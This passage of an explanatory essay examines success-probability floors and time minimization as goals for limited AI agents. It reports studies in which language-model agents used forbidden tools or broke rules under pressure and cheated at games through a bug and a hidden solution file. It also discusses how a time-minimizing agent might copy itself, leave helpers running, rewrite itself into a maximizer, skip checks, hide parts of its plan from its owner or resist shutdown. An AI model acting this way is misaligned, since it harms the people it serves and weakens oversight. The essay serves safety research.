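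Pan and colleagues' agents were required to succeed with at least a set probability, and most succeeded far more often than that. When the required probability was 50%, they succeeded 78% and 89% of the time in two simulated navigation and flight tasks. In two tasks with simulated walking robots whose movements had random errors, the rates were about 80% and 94%.

An exact optimizer would have used up most of that slack. The agent didn't because of how it was trained. When a change to the policy would make the agent faster but less likely to succeed, the training method removes the conflicting part of the change. The agent therefore doesn't learn to trade success for speed as an optimizer does. The resulting policy is probably slower than it needs to be to meet the floor, but a designer may well prefer it.

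Pan and colleagues also varied the floor for one of the walking robots. With a floor of zero, the robot stayed almost still, because standing still had the lowest cost. Floors between 10% and 70% all led to high success rates at moderate cost. Floors of 80% or more raised the cost sharply and improved the success rate only slightly. The floor therefore worked as a rough control for how much weight the agent gave to success. The cost in these tests was not time, and in a pendulum task the agent lowered it by moving more slowly and smoothly.

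### Language-model agents under time pressure

Several recent studies put language-model agents under time pressure or limit their steps. They mostly measure whether the agents break rules rather than whether they give up reliability for speed.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gives 12 models simulated tasks with two tools. The instructions allow one tool and explicitly forbid the other because of its harmful consequences. The allowed tool always returns an error, so an agent can complete the task only by using the forbidden one. If it refuses, it receives up to 12 messages with increasing pressure. In the time-pressure version, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour away.

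Under time pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in 46.4% of scenarios on average, compared with 18.6% without pressure messages. Rates under time pressure ranged from 12.6% for OpenAI's o3 to 81.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five other kinds of pressure, such as financial losses and scarce resources, produced similar averages, between 43% and 49%.

The comparison also overstates the effect of the deadline. Runs with pressure could last up to 156 turns and runs without it only 12, so agents under pressure had many more chances to use the forbidden tool. In the pressured runs, about 35% of the misuse happened before the first pressure message. The deadline existed only in the messages, and the allowed tool could not succeed at any speed, so the benchmark does not test a required probability of success.

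*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) adapted existing tests of travel planning and tool use so that the rules conflicted with the goal. In one example, a traveller has to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m., the rules forbid flying and the fastest train arrives five hours too late. After finding no train that works, the agent books a flight as an exception. Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%.

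GPT-4o therefore broke rules to protect its chance of success, whereas an agent that minimizes time under a required probability of success accepts a lower chance of success, down to that minimum, to save time. All five models that Jiang and Tang tested followed fewer rules under pressure, but only two succeeded more often. Asking GPT-4o to review its own plan for violations did not help; the share of rules it followed still fell from 71% to 53%.

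*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested a real limit on the number of steps. Five models played word games and puzzles on a simulated computer that also contained an exploitable bug and a hidden file with the solution. The researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. Most models cheated more often as the games got harder. Threats and promises in the instructions made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under the more stressful prompts.

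These results suggest that a tight limit can encourage shortcuts even when urgent language does not. But a game with fewer guesses is also harder to win. Cheating increased similarly in two puzzles that Roth and colleagues made harder without reducing the number of moves, so the experiment can't separate the effect of less time from the effect of a lower chance of success. Each combination of model, game and difficulty also had only 10 runs.

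Developers now also train agents to use fewer steps. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) is a survey of such methods.

One of them, OTC-PO, adds a penalty for tool calls to the training objective. *Toward Efficient Agents* reports that this reduces redundant calls without making the answers less accurate. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses a milder penalty, which applies only when an agent exceeds the number of calls in a reference solution by more than a set allowance. Its main reward encourages agents to cover every step of the reference solution, which without a penalty would favour making as many calls as possible.

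A penalty on tool calls is a step penalty, and it is the same whether the agent is checking its work or repeating a pointless search. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each call subtracts 0.02. If the agent is right 94% of the time and one more check would raise this to 95.5%, the check adds only 0.015 to the expected reward, which is less than the penalty, so the agent skips it. Allowing some extra calls without penalty avoids this problem as long as the check fits within the allowance. Unchanged average accuracy after training is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy on any particular kind of task.

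None of these studies gives an agent a required probability of success and measures whether the agent meets it. Such a test would need tasks with a slow, reliable method and a faster, less reliable one, and enough runs to distinguish a 95% success rate from a 93% one.

### Remedies and their cost in time

One remedy is to compare the floor with a cautious estimate instead of the best one. Suppose two plans have both succeeded in 97% of their trial runs, one in 100 runs and the other in 2,000. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a lower confidence bound of about 94.2% for the first plan and 96.4% for the second. With a floor of 95%, the agent can use only the second. But the agent may then stick to a slow, familiar plan and never collect enough data to find out that a new shortcut is reliable enough.

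The strictness of the test also affects speed. If a plan completes 59 trial runs without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that it meets a floor of 95%. But a plan that succeeds 97% of the time has only a 17% chance of passing this test, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has a 55% chance. A designer who relies on the test will often end up with a plan that is much more reliable than the floor requires, and probably slower.

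The margin must be wider when the agent chooses among many plans. Suppose it has ten shortcuts just below the 95% floor, and the designer wants at most a 5% chance that any of them passes. The agent must then require an estimate about 2.6 standard errors above the floor. With a standard error of two points, that would be just over 100%, so no plan could pass. Reducing the standard error to half a point lowers the threshold to 96.3% but takes sixteen times as many trial runs. For the hiker, each extra percentage point adds 1.2 steps, so planning for 96.3% instead of 95% adds about 1.5 steps to an average of 14. The trial runs also take time, so they are worthwhile only if the agent will repeat the task often.

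Another remedy is to test the chosen plan again in fresh runs, because the estimate that led the agent to choose it is likely to be too high. In the example with ten shortcuts at 93%, a second test of the same size would wrongly approve the chosen one only 16% of the time, which reduces the chance that the agent ends up with an unacceptable shortcut from 82% to 13%. This protection weakens if the agent may move on to the next shortcut whenever one fails the second test. The chance that at least one of the ten passes both tests is about 22%.

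Fresh runs help only against random errors. If the simulator makes the brakes too strong, another thousand runs in it will repeat the mistake. Similarly, Khattar and colleagues point out that no rule based only on the predictions of their faulty checker can remove the unsafe actions that it predicts to be safe.

Choosing at random among the candidates, with higher probabilities for higher scores, helped somewhat by reducing the influence of any single overrated candidate. When the checker underestimated how strongly the arm would respond, random choice reduced safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2% of runs and raised the share of runs that finished the task safely. The benefit was smaller with errors in object positions, and most of it disappeared when the choice was too random. Adjusting the weights of safety and progress helped in some tasks and made results worse in others.

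A stricter approach is to prove a lower bound on the success probability. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a function certifies that a system has at least a given probability of reaching its target without entering an unsafe region. Such bounds are conservative, so a planner that relies on them may reject fast plans that meet the required probability. The proof also applies to a model of the system, so if the agent has learned that model from data, the designer still has to find out how far the real system departs from it.

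## Time as the quantity a limited-goal AI minimizes

Even an agent that estimates its chances of success perfectly can cause trouble if time is the wrong quantity for it to minimize. This matters most for advanced AI systems with limited goals, because a required probability of success is one of the simplest ways to give such a system a stopping point.

### Good enough, then fast

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for behaviour that aims at an acceptable outcome instead of the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that a maximizer chooses the same way whether or not it has reached its target, whereas a satisficer behaves differently once it is inside the acceptable range.

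AI safety researchers took up the idea because they wanted systems that do one job and stop. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a task-based agent as one that carries out short-term goals its users give it, rather than making long-term plans and acting on its own initiative.

The standard example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. *Task (AI goal)*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, supposes that the broom gets a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. The broom keeps pouring even though this goal looks limited, with a maximum score of 1. It maximizes its expected score, and it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full enough, since its camera may be faulty, for example. Another bucket always raises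 the probability a little.

Nate Soares made the same point in a talk at Google, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, using a broom that is 99.9% sure of success and has resources to spare. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a version with paperclips. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, even after an AI has apparently made the ten paperclips it was built to make, it gains more from checking them again than from doing nothing.

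Arbital's solution is to let the broom carry out any policy that fills the cauldron with at least 95% probability. This success floor removes the reason to keep pouring, but it doesn't determine which acceptable policy the broom follows. Arbital points out that flooding the whole workshop would also satisfy the rule.

Minimizing time is an obvious way to choose among plans that meet the required probability of success. The idea came up in the comments on Armstrong's (2011) post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. One commenter wrote that people usually want satisfaction rapidly, and another replied that an agent that wants this is an "inverse-of-time-until-satisfaction-is-complete maximiser". The reply identifies the proposal's main weakness, which is that the agent no longer pushes its probability of success to an extreme but does this to speed instead.

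Some work on current AI agents uses the same form for practical reasons. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) selects a language model for a task by requiring a minimum probability of completion and then comparing the energy, money and time each model uses per completed task. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) argues that an agent that removes every conceivable risk from a trivial task has ignored the resources it uses to deliberate.

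### What the clock adds

Suppose the broom looks at the full cauldron and still assigns a 1% chance to being mistaken, and each further look divides this chance by 100. If the broom maximizes its probability of success, it always gains from another look. If it instead minimizes time subject to a 95% probability of success, it stops after the first look because another would take more time. Even a required probability of 99.9% would take only one more look.

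Minimizing time can also make the agent stop early, but only if the time is measured until the agent shuts down, not just until the cauldron is full. Otherwise the broom has no preference about what it does after filling it. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson go further and make shutdown the agent's only final goal, which people help it reach once it has finished its tasks. They argue that an agent whose final goal is easy to reach doesn't need to take dangerous intermediate steps.

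Finally, time is easy to measure with a clock, whereas a designer who wants an agent to minimize its effort or side effects must first define them.

### Faster with more brooms

Soares's talk quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a sufficiently capable system will try to acquire resources to succeed at its task. Russell adds that an optimizer often sets variables left out of its objective to extreme values. If the objective is to minimize time, the number of brooms is one such variable.

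Suppose the cauldron needs 32 buckets, each bucket takes 2 minutes, and a broom can make a working copy of itself in 5 minutes. If all the brooms first copy themselves and then carry water, the job takes the following times:

| Rounds of copying | Brooms | Minutes until full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 |
| 1 | 2 | 37 |
| 2 | 4 | 26 |
| 3 | 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 |

The broom therefore makes seven copies to fill one cauldron. Requiring a minimum probability of success doesn't prevent this, because the copies don't make success less likely.

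However, preparation also takes time. Here, copying beyond eight brooms no longer saves time, whereas a broom that maximizes certainty can always use another. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable. But this protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable. If copying takes 1 minute instead of 5, the best plan uses at least 32 brooms and finishes in 7 minutes, and a program can copy itself even faster, in seconds.

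The copies may also keep running after the job is done. Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, warns that an owner who switches off a machine may face "an army of its minions and hired help" still working on the task. He proposes that the agent count its helpers as parts of itself and make sure that they stop too. If the time to be minimized runs until the last helper has stopped, the agent has less reason to make copies, but only if it recognizes everything it has started.

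Armstrong's post describes a more general danger, that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer is at least as good at reaching any target, and an agent that can rewrite itself may find this change easier than working out a complicated plan. Arbital's *Mild optimization* adds that building a second, unrestricted AI might take the first one very little effort. An agent that only has to meet a required probability of success has no particular reason to do this if it can meet the requirement anyway, but an agent that also minimizes time will do it whenever it is faster.

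A comment on Armstrong's post describes a satisficer that meets its goal by rewriting itself. Sally wants to win an average of 9 paperclips on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can accept 9 or decline and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her average before the toss is only 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximizer, she will decline, which raises the average to 9. She could instead choose a whole policy before the toss and keep to it, which is also how an agent avoids the problem with renewed floors.

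The objection about resources is based on argument and simple calculations like the one above. The planners, robots and racing drones in the experiments could not recruit helpers or rewrite themselves, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

One possible remedy is to optimize less strongly for speed. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which Arbital discusses, picks at random from the best few percent of plans instead of taking the best one. Applied to speed, it would start with ordinary plans that meet the required probability of success and draw one from the fastest 1%. If one ordinary plan in a million involves an army of brooms, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 draws. This works only if the ordinary plans are mostly harmless, and it gives up some speed.

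### Checks and questions

A check takes time, so an agent that minimizes time checks only if it needs to in order to meet the floor on its probability of success. Suppose the floor is 95%, and a check takes 2 minutes and raises the broom's success probability by three percentage points. If the broom succeeds 96% of the time without the check, it has no reason to check. If it succeeds 94% of the time without the check, the fastest plan that meets the floor is to check in one run out of three.

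The broom would skip checks that protect something other than the goal, however high the required probability of success. Asking the owner whether the floor may get wet, for example, takes time and doesn't make a full cauldron any more likely. It may even make one less likely, since the owner can say no.

A designer can make the owner's approval part of the definition of success. The broom then has to ask, but it also has a reason to get a yes as fast as possible, for instance by hiding the difficult part of its plan. Alternatively, the designer can stop the clock while the broom waits for an answer. But if the broom can work during the pause, asking a slow owner a question gives it extra time that isn't counted, so it will ask questions whose answers it doesn't need.

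An agent loses less time waiting for a human's answer if it has other work to do, so it asks more often and takes up more of the human's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for an answer itself or ask a human who is not always available. In one case, a search succeeds half the time and the human is available half the time. If the agent has no other work, it searches first, and the human has to answer in 50% of tasks. If it has other work to do while it waits, it asks immediately, and the human answers in 75% of tasks.

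The definition of the objective implies that a perfect optimizer would skip unnecessary checks, so this objection needs no experiment to support it. How far trained systems behave this way is an empirical question that the studies of language-model agents do not settle.

### Seconds, steps and total work

Counting steps instead of seconds seems to avoid some of these problems, because a broom that waits for its owner takes no steps. But the count depends on what the designer calls a step. Suppose the broom needs 1 minute to tell another broom to do the job, and also 1 minute to put the cauldron under a gutter before a night of certain rain, which fills it in 10 hours.

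| Method | Actions by the first broom | Minutes until full | Minutes of work by all brooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry 32 buckets | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Make seven copies, then carry the water together | 7 | 23 | 99 |
| Tell another broom to carry the buckets | 1 | 65 | 65 |
| Put the cauldron under the gutter | 1 | 601 | 1 |

A broom that tries to fill a cauldron in as little time as possible makes copies of itself to share the work. If it minimized its own actions instead, it would be indifferent between handing the job to another broom and waiting for rain to fill the cauldron, because its count doesn't include work it doesn't do itself.

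Software agents can reduce their step counts in the same way. One tool call can run a script with a thousand commands, and one message can set another agent to work for a week. A penalty per step therefore encourages the agent to combine many small, reviewable actions into a large one that is harder to supervise, because a person who reviews each step sees only the instruction and the result.

A designer could count every command inside a script and every action by a helper. This corrects the most obvious omission, but waiting still adds nothing to the count, so an agent could take a month on a job that its owner needs today. Counting seconds instead penalizes an agent for waiting for permission and ignores how many machines are running at once. It also depends on the hardware, so the same plan can look acceptable on a fast computer and too slow on a busy one.

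The last column of the table suggests a better quantity, the total work of the agent and everything it employs. But total work is also incomplete. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists computation, information, money, risk and human attention among the things an agent spends when it decides what to do, and no single clock measures all of them.

The argument against step counts is arithmetic, and anyone can check it by counting the steps of the same plan in two ways. Only experiments can show how often trained agents find and use such gaps.

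### A late cauldron and a flooded workshop

Suppose the broom can carry buckets, which takes 64 minutes and fills the cauldron on time in 96% of runs and late in the other 4%. It can also open a sluice, which takes 10 minutes and works in 95% of runs but floods the workshop in the other 5%. If the required probability of success is 95%, the fastest acceptable choice is to open the sluice every time. A flood and a late cauldron count equally as failures under this requirement.

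The floor limits the harm from failure, because no more than 5% of runs can fail, but it places no limit on harm in successful runs, such as one in which the broom fills the cauldron and also floods the workshop.

Retries make the problem harder to see. In *When Is Smaller Greener?*, the time per completed task is again $U/q$, however many retries the designer allows. Suppose one model takes 3 minutes per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while another takes 6 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time. The first uses 5 minutes per completed task and the second about 6.7. With up to four attempts, the faster model also completes more than 97% of tasks, so it meets a 95% floor. But it fails twice for every three successes, while the slower model fails once for every nine, so the faster model has six times as many failures per completed task. If a failed attempt can delete a file or send a wrong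 payment, the faster model is the worse choice.

The paper recommends setting the required probability according to the risk of a failed action. The requirement is then used both to ensure success and to limit the danger from failures. A user who raises it because failures are dangerous also trades speed for reliability in cases where failures are harmless. The agent may also meet the higher requirement by retrying more often, which can increase the number of dangerous failures.

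### More time, or more reliability

If speed itself causes trouble, the designer can set a fixed time limit and give no reward for finishing earlier. With a limit of 90 minutes, the broom does not need copies, because it can carry all the water in 64 minutes.

An agent with a time allowance still needs a way to choose among the plans that fit within it. A comment on *EJT's Shortform* suggests short, separate runs in which the agent learns to finish correctly with the least computation. The agent shuts down when it submits its answer or when the time runs out. If the broom similarly minimizes total work within 90 minutes, the rain is too slow, and carrying the buckets itself takes the least work of the three remaining methods in the table. But if the sluice is also available and meets the required probability of success, the broom will open it, because that takes even less work. The allowance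 therefore removes the need to hurry but doesn't make the workshop any safer.

A time allowance also leaves some reasons to gather power. According to *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an agent that cares only about a limited period still seeks resources that are useful within it, and has a reason to avoid being shut down early. It could also get help now by promising something after the period ends, since it doesn't care what happens then. Tyler points out that if nothing after the cut-off date counts, the agent can push its problems past that date, as with waste that starts to leak the day after.

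Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed a more general alternative to minimization. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the user specifies a range of acceptable values for several quantities, called an aspiration set. The agent has to bring their expected totals into that range, and it uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. It never combines the quantities into a single score. For the broom, the set might require an expected time between 60 and 90 minutes and an expected volume between 90% and 100% of the cauldron. Seven copies would then finish too quickly. In the simplest version, described in *Aspiration-based designs 2*, the agent makes the expected value of one quantity equal to a target, and it is guaranteed to succeed if the target is attainable.

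This approach works better for time and water than for the probability of success, because an upper limit on that probability would force a reliable agent to fail on purpose. The approach also shifts much of the difficulty to defining the safety criteria.

A higher floor is the simplest remedy, and it helps with failures that the agent can detect and prevent, but it also increases the need for resources. Suppose a broom breaks down in 10% of runs, and any one working broom can finish the job. A 99% floor then requires two brooms, a 99.9% floor three, and a 99.9999% floor six. As the floor approaches 100%, the agent behaves increasingly like the maximizer that the floor was supposed to replace. No floor rules out floods in successful runs, because they don't count as failures.

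### A separate limit on harm

The more direct remedy is to limit harm and failure separately:

$$P(\text{goal reached})\ge p,\qquad P(\text{harm})\le h.$$

If the chance of a flood were limited to 1%, the broom could open the sluice in only one run out of five. The average time would rise from 10 minutes to about 53.

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, November 2026) includes an example of how such a limit works. A ship has to reach a port on a river with an island in the middle, while a random wind pushes it backwards and towards one bank. It has an accident if it hits the island or leaves the river. It can also anchor permanently in shallow water, which is safe but doesn't get it to the port. The planner maximizes the probability of reaching the port while keeping the probability of never having an accident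 above a required level.

| Required safety | Reaches the port | Anchors for good | Has an accident | Permitted accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 85% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% | 15% |
| 65% | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% | 35% |

At 85% safety, about 60% of trips miss the port, but three quarters of those end with the ship at anchor. Under a success floor of 40% alone, this policy would count the same as one that also reaches the port in 40% of trips but wrecks the ship in the other 60%. If the clock stopped at failure, failure-seeking bias might even favour the second policy.

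The planner used all the permitted risk at 95% and 85%, for the same reason that an optimizer gives up any probability of success above the required minimum. The 65% limit had no effect, because even the policy with the best chance of reaching the port has an accident in only 33.1% of trips. A separate limit therefore controls how much harm the agent may cause, but the agent will usually cause that much if it helps with the objective.

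The benefit of accepting more risk also varies. When Omidi and colleagues lowered the safety requirement from 95% to 93.2%, the ship reached the port in 16.0% of trips instead of 8.3%, a gain of about 4.3 percentage points for each point of extra risk. When the requirement was near 67%, one more point of risk added only about 1.1 points. Since the gain per point can only be larger at stricter requirements, these figures imply that no policy is more than about 97% safe. An operator who required 99% would get no plan and would have to decide whether the ship should sail.

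This evidence comes from calculations on a simplified model that Omidi and colleagues built from simulated wind, and their guarantees apply only to that model. The planner also maximizes the chance of arrival and doesn't track time. The example therefore supports having a separate limit and shows that an optimizer uses all that the limit allows, but it doesn't test what happens when the agent also tries to arrive quickly.

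Limiting harm is harder for an AI system with a broad task than for the ship, whose designers could list every kind of accident in advance. A limit on floods, for example, would not protect the neighbour's well from the broom. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* therefore treats low impact, questions to the user and mild optimization as separate parts of a limited AI. *Mild optimization* also warns against asking an agent to minimize its impact, because the agent might then search for strange plans that exploit flaws in the impact measure. A fixed limit on impact removes some of this incentive, since the agent gains nothing by going further below it. The limit also has to cover harm that appears after the agent has stopped, because a broom that minimizes time can otherwise leave the sluice open when it shuts down.
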